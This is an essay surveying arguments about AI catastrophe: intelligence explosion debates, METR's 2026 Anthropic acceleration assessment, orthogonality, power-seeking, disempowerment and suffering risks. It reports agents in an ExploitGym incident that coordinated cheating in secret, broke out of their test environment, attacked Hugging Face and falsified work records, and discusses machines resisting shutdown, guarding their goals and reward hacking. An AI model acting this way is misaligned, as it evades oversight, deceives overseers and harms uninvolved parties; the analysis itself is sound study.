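The last of these depends heavily on the scale of measurement. In chess, a fixed gap in Elo rating corresponds to fixed odds, with 400 points meaning roughly ten to one. If a program's rating grows steadily, its odds against a given opponent therefore grow exponentially. Chalmers had already conceded that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He asked only for a scale that roughly matches the ordinary meaning of intelligence, but Thorstad can fairly reply that nobody has supplied one.

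The point about ideas is harder to answer, but it doesn't settle the question either. Thorstad's own example is Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, yet the doublings continued because companies put far more labour and money into research. In an intelligence explosion, machines supply the extra labour. The outcome then depends on whether the supply of machine researchers grows faster than the problems get harder, and the fall in productivity alone doesn't show whether it will. Thorstad acknowledges that he is describing what a fixed amount of research yields, and that some models of an explosion already include diminishing returns.

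His strongest objections are to the arguments that Chalmers and Bostrom gave. The comparison with Turing covers only the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that growth would last. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

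Bostrom treated the speed of progress as the design effort applied, divided by how hard the next improvement is. To get runaway growth, he supposed that improvements become easier as the machine becomes more intelligent, and he cited Moore's law as support. That law supports his assumption only if research effort stayed roughly constant while machines doubled in intelligence every 18 months. But research effort rose enormously, and nobody thinks a chip with twice as many transistors is twice as intelligent. The proportionality thesis therefore remains unproven over many generations, though it could still be true.

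### Bodies, networks and superteachers

In a 2012 commentary on Chalmers's essay, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that a mind improving itself in isolation, like a "brain in a vat", could not become superhuman, because intelligence develops through a constant exchange between a body and its surroundings. He expected superhuman intelligence only as a distributed network of people, computers and other technologies.

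Chalmers answered that year, in a reply to 26 commentaries, that if bodies and culture are crucial to intelligence, developers can give the machine a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings along with its brain. This is a good answer to the claim that such a machine is impossible, but a weaker one to doubts about speed, because a machine that has to learn from physical experiments or conversations with people has to wait for them, however fast it thinks. Heylighen's objection then becomes another example of the bottlenecks Thorstad describes.

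Chalmers thought several other commentators had not addressed his actual argument. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that a series of ever smaller improvements can converge on a limit. This is true, but Chalmers had defined each step as an improvement of at least a fixed size, so a critic has to argue that such steps will run out. The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion was too weak to matter, partly because human IQ scores are already rising by three points a decade. Chalmers replied that this adds up to only 90 points in three hundred years, far less than the difference between a mouse and a person.

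He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he suspected that his argument might depend largely on it. A teacher at one of his talks came closer to addressing it, asking whether a teaching explosion would follow if we could train a "superteacher" who was better than any existing teacher at training teachers. Presumably it wouldn't, because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and human brains can absorb only so much. Anyone who accepts the original argument has to explain why designing AI is different. One difference is that an AI designer can change the design and the hardware, whereas teachers can't give their pupils bigger or faster brains.

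Chalmers also argued that even if algorithms were already near their limit, machines could still be faster and more numerous. He imagined a being that did in one second what took hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project five years. It would be far beyond us in practice, whether or not anyone called it more intelligent.

### The evidence from Anthropic in 2026

By 2026 AI systems were doing enough AI research that people looked for the feedback Good had described. The most detailed attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3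 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

In the main measurement, an index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's reservations that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

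Anthropic employees using the best internal model gave a much higher figure for themselves, estimating on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded these informal polls as very weak evidence, but a bottleneck would produce a large gap between individual and company-wide gains. If, for illustration, AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast. Even if AI did its 55% instantly, the whole would go only about 2.2 times as fast. Further acceleration would require AI to take over the rest, and METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. It found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in this finding.

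METR's result is evidence of feedback, since better AI appears to be speeding up the creation of better AI. It is weak evidence for the proportionality thesis, which concerns what happens over many generations. Thorstad's complaint about Turing, that he sampled one point on the curve, could also be made against a single before-and-after comparison. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI would design its successors without people, less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that acceleration will continue, which is disputed. Outsiders also can't check much of METR's case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

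Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November saying that Anthropic had met this threshold. The company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The filing is a forecast by people with unusually good information, and a sensible reason to take precautions early, but it does not report any new observation of an intelligence explosion.

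In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. Research there combined people, models and many computers, which looks more like Heylighen's network than Good's solitary machine. Nobody has yet observed a machine carrying out the whole cycle by itself.

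### Which arguments need a sudden leap?

Chalmers's conclusion allows decades for each step after human-level AI, so even his argument does not require a leap within days or months. One well-known argument for catastrophe, which Thorstad attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, does require one. In this argument, a machine improves so quickly that its project leaves every rival behind, and it becomes powerful enough to impose its goals on the world. If those goals are bad, nobody can stop it. Without the leap, rivals have time to keep up and people have time to notice problems and react, so the claim that people would get only one chance to make such a machine safe also fails.

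Thorstad accepts that people can argue for existential risk without assuming a leap in machine intelligence, and he commends the attempt. But he thinks they must also show how abilities such as hacking, making money and influencing people could lead to an existential catastrophe and not just a terrible disaster. He points to growing agreement that even someone who used every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fall far short. He also argues that if the danger is distant, today's safety research may not apply to the machines that eventually cause it, and later generations may be better placed to act. This last argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because the systems that worry people are already helping to build their successors.

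Other arguments, such as Chalmers's pessimism about confining a superintelligence, depend on how capable machines become, not on how quickly. The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence are claims about how goals relate to intelligence, so they would not be weakened if machines took fifty years to surpass us. A treacherous turn requires a system that can tell when it is safe to misbehave. People could also lose their influence gradually, without a sudden jump in machine intelligence or any one machine far cleverer than the rest.

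Slower growth helps with these dangers mainly because people can learn from smaller failures first. How much they can learn depends on the time between generations. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic made progress in one year that would once have taken about two, so safety research had about half as long to catch up.

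## Why would a machine do harm that nobody intended?

However quickly machines overtake people, they are dangerous only if they use their ability in harmful ways. The usual argument that they would do so rests on indifference, and it goes roughly like this:

1. A machine can be extremely intelligent and have almost any final goal, so becoming more intelligent won't correct a bad one.
2. Whatever its final goal, the machine will probably find it useful to survive, to keep that goal unchanged and to acquire resources.
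3. The final goal of a powerful machine may leave out something that people care about.
4. If the machine is powerful enough to overcome resistance, it will take what it needs, even if people need the same things to live.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the first two claims as the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. Neither thesis requires the machine's goal to be malicious. Chalmers thinks people couldn't expect to survive in the long run alongside a machine that valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence. Even a machine that valued all conscious life might not preserve humans in particular.

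### The paperclip maximiser, step by step

The paperclip maximiser is the best-known illustration of this argument. Bostrom used it in 2003 and did not mean it as a forecast.

The machine may understand that its owner only wanted to sell stationery. That knowledge helps it predict what the owner will do, but gives it no reason to stop, because its goal is about paperclips, not the owner's intentions. The story assumes that understanding what people want doesn't make a machine want it too.

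A machine built to make paperclips can't make any once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, even if it places no value on its own existence. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, makes the same point about a chess-playing robot. He predicts that, unless its designers are very careful, the robot will copy itself onto other machines, steal resources and resist anyone who tries to unplug it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) he calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Careful design could prevent them, but he doubts that designers can do it by blocking one behaviour at a time. A machine designed to avoid altering its own code, for instance, might build another machine to do the work.

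The maximiser also has a reason to protect its goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines it considering whether to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. It would judge the choice by the number of paperclips, its only standard. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its old goal. But it would switch if doing so led to more paperclips. For example, a stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it meets unless the maximiser adopts the new goal, and promise a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does.

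*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. This seems right as a point about consistency. But a paperclip maximiser still cares about future paperclips while it is deciding whether to change its goal, and it can predict that there will be fewer if it does. A machine that acts on such predictions would keep its goal whether or not rationality required it to.

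Finally, the machine needs matter and energy. Bostrom says that humans might threaten it and are certainly physical resources. This step assumes that the machine could defeat everyone who objected and that taking things would be easier than trading for them. Bostrom concedes that an agent without easy ways to expand may not find extra resources worth the effort, and that rivals of similar power would complicate matters in ways nobody fully understands.

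A modest goal isn't obviously safer. Bostrom considers a machine that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be certain that they all meet the specification, so it could acquire more equipment to check them, and then check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the machine will carry on if it has nothing better to do and no reason to save resources. However, this applies only to a machine that tries to make the probability of meeting its goal as high as possible. A machine that only needed to be 99% sure would stop.

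### Does intelligence bring good values with it?

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, and Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple machine might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is fairly easy to believe if "intelligence" means, as it does for Bostrom, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, since that skill can be used for almost any goal.

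The orthogonality thesis is also little evidence about which minds are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people defend the thesis as a theoretical possibility and then use it as though it made hostile AI probable. That objection is fair to some uses of the thesis. Bostrom's separate reason to worry was that a machine that only calculates pi would probably be easier to build than one with humanlike values. This was plausible when people expected to write a machine's goals by hand, but it is less obvious for systems that learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

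Long before computers, philosophers argued about whether a rational being would have to be moral. Hume held that reason can't supply values, which would allow a rational being to want anything, but Kant thought that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be fully moral.

Chalmers considered what would follow for machines if Kant was right that rationality leads to morality. If intelligence also goes along with rationality, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting superintelligence would presumably be benign. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would reason its way to abandoning its goal. But developers would find it harder to control the values of later machines, because a sufficiently intelligent successor might reject inherited values as irrational, possibly including those that people had chosen for their own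 protection.

Chalmers leaned towards Hume, though he wasn't certain. He also saw gaps in the Kantian argument that intelligent machines would be safe. A machine might be intelligent without being rational, or Kant might have meant a kind of reason that already includes morality, which a brilliant machine could lack.

Bostrom also separates skill at planning from full rationality. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be superb at planning. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, a machine might plan superbly without being fully rational in that sense.

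Philosophers dispute all three of the conditions that Häggström says must hold for morality to keep us safe. There must be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover them, and an agent that knows them must be compelled to act on them.

Even a moral machine might not be safe for people. If the true morality is to maximise pleasure, such a machine might turn all matter, including us, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom discussed this possibility in *Superintelligence* and suggested a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and the other hundred billion galaxies are used to maximise pleasure. A Kantian who wants to rely on moral machines would have to show that morality favours human survival, rather than assume it as most people do.

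### One word with two meanings

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They accept the orthogonality thesis too, but they deny that anyone can combine the two claims into an argument. People fear superintelligence because it would have the general kind of intelligence that humans have, and much more of it. General intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it matters. The orthogonality thesis, by contrast, is true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

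Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved Go program. According to the standard argument, the program can work out that it won't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet the argument seems to assume that the program can't work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this distinction arbitrary. The program already has to think beyond the game to consider its power supply, so they ask why it would never question its goal.

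Häggström replies that the program can consider such thoughts and reject them as false, just as a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins", the program can reject the claim that killing everyone is bad when the number of wins stays the same. If "bad" means something else, such as "causing suffering", the program can agree that killing everyone is bad and carry on, because it doesn't care about suffering.

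This answers the charge that the argument switches meanings, since everything the program does is now instrumental reasoning. But the answer assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal by which it judges everything else, and Häggström admits that his defence is slightly circular for that reason. People don't seem to work this way, since they have many conflicting goals and can use one to criticise another.

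A machine with a similar mixture might well revise its goals when it thought about them. The result would depend on the starting mixture, and we might not like it. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea that a machine's goals might drift towards one of a limited number of resting points. If so, developers would have to find out which resting points are good for people and start the machine near one of them.

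Müller and Cannon also concede that a highly capable instrumental system could do very serious, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. Their objection therefore rules out less of the danger than it first seems to, though they think controlling such a system would be a different kind of problem.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

For years, the case for instrumental convergence rested mostly on examples. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the thesis for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and a reward function gives each state a number. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. They define the power of a state, roughly, as the best reward an agent could get from there on,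 averaged over many possible reward functions, so an agent in a high-power state can do well at many different goals.

A small decision tree shows the idea:

```
start --- left ----> OFF
  |
  +------ right ---> hub ---> A
                      |
                      +-----> B
```

The agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches, and only that state's reward counts. Suppose we know nothing about its goal, so we give OFF, A and B each a random reward between 0 and 1. Each is equally likely to be the best of the three, so going left to OFF is optimal one time in three, and going right to A or B is optimal two times in three. The average reward at OFF is 1/2, while the better of A and B averages 2/3. With nine end states on the right, going right would be optimal nine times in ten.

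The proof relies on symmetry and doesn't need the rewards to be random. If OFF is best under a goal, swapping the rewards of OFF and A gives a goal under which A is best, so the agent should go right. Each goal that favours left is therefore paired with one that favours right. Goals under which B is best also favour right, but they aren't in any of these pairs, because B is still best after the swap. So more goals favour right than left.

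Turner and colleagues proved that, roughly speaking, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to choose the larger of two sets of options whenever that set contains a copy of the smaller one. This kind of symmetry exists in many environments where someone can shut the agent down. In those environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open, which usually means staying on.

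Turner and colleagues acknowledge some of the theorem's limits. It is about perfectly optimal agents, and they leave extending the theory to trained systems for later work. "Most" refers to a count of reward functions, and we can't tell from the count which one a developer will end up with. An agent that gets a reward only for being off should go left, even if there are a thousand states on the right.

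An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a later work by Turner, gives a counterexample with two actions. The first leads to a state with power 3/4 and is optimal a third of the time, while the second leads to a state with power 2/3 and is optimal two-thirds of the time.

### An agent with random desires

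In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that results like these do much to support predictions of catastrophe. He starts by distinguishing what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. Likewise, resources might be useful to a machine that has no good reason to pursue them. To predict what the machine will do, we need to know what is worth pursuing.

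Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we draw at random from all possible desires. Sia can care about anything, including how an outcome comes about. Given any two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to turn humanity into computers. When there are more options, or a series of decisions, she is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

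Sia's preference for later choices is easiest to see in a game where she can take today's prize and stop, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are ten prizes, the first is her favourite only one time in ten, so she waits nine times in ten. The same reasoning favours going right in the decision tree.

But Gallow shows that this isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. If she picks a complete plan at the beginning and sticks to it, she will probably play, because far more of the possible plans start with roulette than with the safe option.

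Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, better technology or greater intelligence. He also points out that one action can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either. He concludes that instrumental convergence at best weakly supports the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

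This argument depends heavily on Sia's desires being random, so that she is as likely to want some pointless sequence of events as anything a person would recognise as a goal. Even if no complete plan is more likely than another to suit her, we still don't know how many of the best plans include a step such as getting more computing power. That step often helps with the goals people actually give machines, such as writing software or making money.

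In an exchange with critics, Gallow agrees that the way he spreads probability over possible desires is the right target for objections, and he asks what distribution they would use instead. The question is reasonable, but nobody can answer it by argument alone, because the right distribution depends on what training produces.

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic difficulty. Convergence arguments rest on the claim that survival and resources "promote" most goals, so they need an account of what promoting a goal is. He considers several accounts, including ones based on raising the probability of success, and argues that they don't support the dangerous version of the convergence thesis.

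### Do trained systems behave like this?

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are built on language models, and nobody writes a final goal into them. Developers train a model to predict text and then adjust it, for example by rewarding answers they like. Chalmers adopted the working assumption that advanced machines would have values, and admitted that this might be anthropomorphic. Gallow points out that much existing technology performs tasks without wanting anything. He adds that a machine trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want something random.

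Omohundro expected powerful machines to become maximisers whatever their original design. He gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, wasting time and energy, and others can exploit these preferences to take the person's money. A machine that could modify itself would try to remove such inconsistencies, until it behaved as though it were maximising a single measure of value.

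Bostrom is less sure about this, at least for inconsistent beliefs. An agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and saves the effort of removing them. Bostrom's view seems closer to the truth for present systems, which mostly can't redesign themselves at will.

A system doesn't have to be a perfect maximiser to acquire a goal that nobody intended. In another of Omohundro's examples, a chess robot counts its wins. If its goal is to make that count as high as possible, it can stop playing chess and raise the number directly. Researchers now call it "reward hacking" when a system gets a good score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

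The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 began with something like this. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated it in August. OpenAI had been testing its agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, and by mistake some of the tasks had no legitimate solution. More than 1,200 agents set up an unauthorised message board inside a software cache and used it to coordinate their cheating. They believed that an automated examiner would read their logs and fail any solution reached by reverse engineering. Hundreds of them broke out of the test environment, some attacked Hugging Face's systems, and they falsified the records of their work.

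None of the agents had instructions to harm Hugging Face. The company had nothing to do with the test, and the agents harmed it because attacking it looked useful. This fits the argument about indifference well, and the investigators described the incident as a demonstration of instrumental convergence.

A more modest interpretation is that this was ordinary reward hacking on a large scale, in which the agents were trying to pass and did whatever seemed likely to help. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, argued in September that this interpretation leaves too much out. The agents worked hard to get themselves better internet access, and in their written reasoning they often described it as a general capability that might help the group, without connecting it to any particular cheat. This behavior is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

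Still, this was an accident, not a controlled experiment, so we can't infer from it how often such behaviour would occur under other conditions. The agents were communicating, so they don't count as 1,200 independent cases. What a model writes while reasoning may also not be what caused its actions.

Some agents sacrificed their own environments to pass information to others. This may still be compatible with a survival drive because, as Bostrom argued in 2012, if software can copy itself, the survival of any particular copy may matter little as long as something continues to pursue the goal.

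The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the whole planet into computers to help with the work. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the hypothesis without any machine taking over the planet. This doesn't refute Minsky, whose machine had no goal but the proof and enough power to seize whatever would help. Ordinary mathematical work was enough to find the proof, whereas in the other 2026 case, some of the ExploitGym tasks had no honest solution, so an agent could pass them only by breaking the rules. That difference may matter for present systems.

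## What kinds of catastrophe do the arguments describe?

People who talk about AI "doom" often mean different things. Some mean that everyone dies, others that people live under a dictator forever, and others that people slowly stop mattering. *varieties of doom* distinguishes seven layers that differ morally. The outermost is a world in which machines satisfy every human desire at least as well as other people do. These outcomes have different causes, so someone can think one likely and another nearly impossible.

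### Extinction and permanent rule

A machine indifferent to people would drive them extinct only if it could overpower them, no longer needed them and gained by taking what they live on. If any of these conditions failed, people might survive, though perhaps not in charge. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe "value extinction", in which some form of humanity survives but a machine runs the future according to values that everyone alive today would find worthless.

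Machines could gain a great deal of power without people losing theirs. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks when people would lose power. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), he considers three possibilities: machines might actively exercise power over people, weaken people's ability to get what they want, or take over the main role in deciding humanity's future. The third could happen even while everyone lived comfortably.

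Lasting rule by the machines' owners requires machines that obey, which is almost the opposite technical condition. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and dictators eventually die. Obedient machines could replace those soldiers and officials, and might go on enforcing their owner's instructions after the owner's death. Progress in making machines obey their owners would therefore make this outcome easier to bring about, unless many people had such machines or the law could still restrain the owners.

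According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires that people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it. The second condition is much harder to establish, since many regimes that looked permanent have fallen.

### Machines that inherit the economy's aims

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, assumes that engineers have solved the problem most of this literature is about and can give a machine whatever goals they intend. He then asks which goals would prevail in an economy under neoliberal policy, where governments mainly support markets and avoid interfering with them.

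His answer is growth, whether or not anybody chooses it. Firms that keep more of their earnings can invest more, so they outgrow the rest, and the economy fills up with firms and decision-making software that behave as though growth were the goal. For all firms together, he writes retained earnings as:

RE = F(R, L, K) − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

Firms produce output from natural resources, labour and capital, which includes intelligent machines. From this output they pay wages, returns to the households that own capital, and net taxes, and they cover the wear on their equipment. Competition favours firms that raise output and cut these costs. Wages would fall to what workers need to survive, or to nothing if machines were cheaper. Governments would mostly serve the markets.

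Pueyo thinks owners would suffer too. Suppose two firms of equal size each earn 10% a year on their capital. One pays half of that to its owners and grows by 5% a year, while the other reinvests everything and grows by 10%. After fifty years the second firm is about ten times as large. Pueyo therefore expects firms with no effective owners, or owned only by other firms, to outcompete the rest. Machines would replace senior managers as well. The economy could keep growing as firms sold to one another, with people either absent or "exploited for no purpose".

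Bostrom suggested that even a tiny share of an astronomically large economy would make people rich. Pueyo replies that this depends on which parts of the economy grow. If online services multiply a thousandfold while land and energy stay scarce, food might become too expensive for someone with a tiny share.

Pueyo's remedy is degrowth, which means shrinking the economy's use of energy and materials and improving people's lives through redistribution, sharing and democracy. One tool is a "common good balance sheet", which rates firms on their social and environmental performance so that customers and governments can favour the better ones. Competition would then reward that performance. He finds some hope in the threat to owners and managers, because it gives powerful people a selfish reason to support the change.

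Pueyo's argument has gaps, some of which he admits. His thought experiment assumes away nearly all political and technical limits, so it shows where unrestrained competition might lead, not where actual competition is heading. The weakest part concerns owners, because somebody usually owns the firm that reinvests everything and can vote to take money out. Pueyo answers that firms could manipulate owners into identifying with them, as some already do with workers. But if engineers can give machines the goals they intend, owners could have their own machines to warn them of the manipulation.

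The competition Pueyo describes is also an obstacle to his remedy, because a country that adopted degrowth alone would probably lose ground to countries that kept growing. He recognises this and wants to begin by bringing international markets under democratic control, although he says globalisation is making this harder.

### Losing influence without a takeover

In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar drift, but their argument doesn't depend on a superintelligence or an especially neoliberal economy. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. If AI does more of the work, produces more of what people read and watch, and handles more of the business of government, people have fewer ways to steer these systems back towards their interests. Losses in one area also make losses in the others more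 likely. People could permanently lose their influence even if every AI system did roughly what its developer wanted.

For this outcome to occur, AI must be able to replace people in most of the roles that give them leverage, institutions must gain by using it, and people must fail to stop the process while they still can. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that an early stage wouldn't need autonomous machines. Teams of people and AI assistants might outcompete people working alone while producing work that fits human values less well.

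Jedlička (2026) raises the sociological objection that people fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he says that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds the process up but none that slows it down, and that they treat the public as onlookers. As examples of resistance, he points to the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI. He also doubts that the United States, China and the European Union would all follow one path, because their institutions differ so much.

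He is right that the process wouldn't be smooth, but resistance can fail, as the Luddites' resistance to mechanical looms did. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and in this scenario employers need workers less each year. Differences between countries are a better reason for hope, if at least one large country keeps its people in charge and can hold its own against the others.

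*How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that people will keep the vote and the power to regulate AI. These are real powers, but formal authority can outlast actual influence. The British government still acts in the name of the King, who decides very little. That example also counts against a quiet decline, because English kings lost much of their power openly, through civil war and revolution.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) is more pessimistic about rights. It argues that property and contract rights protect people through trade only while trading is worth more to the AI than breaking the deal. It compares this to *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another pathway that made the mitochondrion dispensable. Once trading is no longer worth more to the AI, laws could protect people only if they still bound the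 machines when people had no leverage, and it is hard to see who would enforce them.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

Competition could also produce misery. Sotala and Gloor discuss Bostrom's worry about a future in which most minds are digital workers. If anxious or unhappy minds were more productive, firms would have reason to run enormous numbers of them. Robin Hanson expects digital workers to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor point out that this requires profit and well-being to coincide.

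Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on a scale far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. Such an outcome need not involve most of the population. By one estimate they cite, a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them lived in agony, ten quadrillion would be suffering, even if all the others were happy. They call this an astronomical suffering outcome. They also describe a "net" suffering outcome, in which mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some point in time, and a "pan-generational" one, in which this is true of everyone who will ever live, counted together.

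A superintelligence could cause such an outcome in several ways:

- It might build worker programs that feel pain, because pain is an efficient way to steer behaviour. Sotala and Gloor call these "suffering subroutines".
- It might run simulations of people or animals detailed enough to be conscious, and mistreat or destroy them. Bostrom called this "mind crime". The purpose might be research, or blackmailing another agent that cares about suffering.
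- It might have nearly the right values, with one terrible flaw. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they might cause improper dreams. A machine that learned values from history might give similar ideas too much weight.

A superintelligence could also be the best protection against catastrophe. If it had good values and became the highest authority in the world, it could end ruinous competition and stop people from using technology for cruelty, such as by creating games full of conscious characters who exist only to be hurt.

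Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are about as probable as extinction, but they support this by listing plausible routes without estimating their probabilities. Nobody knows which programs could suffer, and the answer could greatly change the scale of the problem. Sotala and Gloor also quote the more optimistic view that people are "not evil, just lazy", so factory farming might disappear if growing meat from cells became cheaper. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes unintended suffering, deliberate harm and suffering that occurs naturally. The argument about laziness applies mostly to unintended suffering.

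Making a machine's values more human could lower the chance of extinction but raise the chance of something worse, if those values end up only nearly right. A paperclip maximiser has no goal that involves torturing anyone. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* argues that a more humanlike superintelligence may be more inclined to make people suffer.

Take an invented choice between two designs. The first gives an even chance of extinction or a good future. The second gives a 10% chance of extinction, an 88% chance of a good future and a 2% chance of vast suffering. Count a good future as 1, extinction as 0 and vast suffering as −*s*:

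First design: 0.5

Second design: 0.88 − 0.02*s*

The second is better if *s* is less than 19. A classical utilitarian, who lets happiness balance an equal amount of misery, would choose the second unless the suffering was much greater in scale than the happiness. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture would choose the first, although it makes extinction five times as likely. Sotala and Gloor prefer measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other, so that people with different values can support them.

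### When two dangers are better than one

Miller argues in *When two existential risks are better than one* (2019) that hostile AGI and the Great Filter may be an exception to the usual rule that evidence for a second danger is bad news. Hanson proposed the Great Filter to explain why we see no civilisations in space. *Two Types of Future Filters* defines it as all the obstacles between dead matter and an expanding, visible civilisation. We may be safe from the hardest obstacle if it is one we have already passed, such as the origin of life, but if it is still ahead, something destroys or halts nearly every civilisation that gets as far as ours.

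Miller assumes that we face at most one of the two dangers, a hostile AGI or a filter that lies ahead of us. The usual reason is that a hostile AGI would spread through space after destroying its makers, and we would expect to see some sign of it, but we have not. The filter must therefore be something else, and if it lies ahead, it would probably stop us before we built such an AGI.

In a small model with invented numbers, a civilisation that fears two dangers is more likely to survive than one that fears only one. Of 400 civilisations like ours, a filter will destroy 80, hostile AGI will destroy another 80, and 240 will survive. Half of each group have sound methods and fear only the danger that will destroy them, if there is one. The other half have worthless methods and toss a coin to decide whether to fear each danger.

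| What the civilisation fears | Will survive | Filter will destroy | AGI will destroy | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the filter | 30 | 50 | 10 | 33% |
| Both dangers | 30 | 10 | 10 | 60% |

The 50 civilisations in the first row include 40 whose sound methods found a real filter. The second row includes no civilisations with sound methods, because the two fears can't both be correct. A civilisation that fears both can conclude that its methods are worthless and go back to the original odds of 240 in 400.

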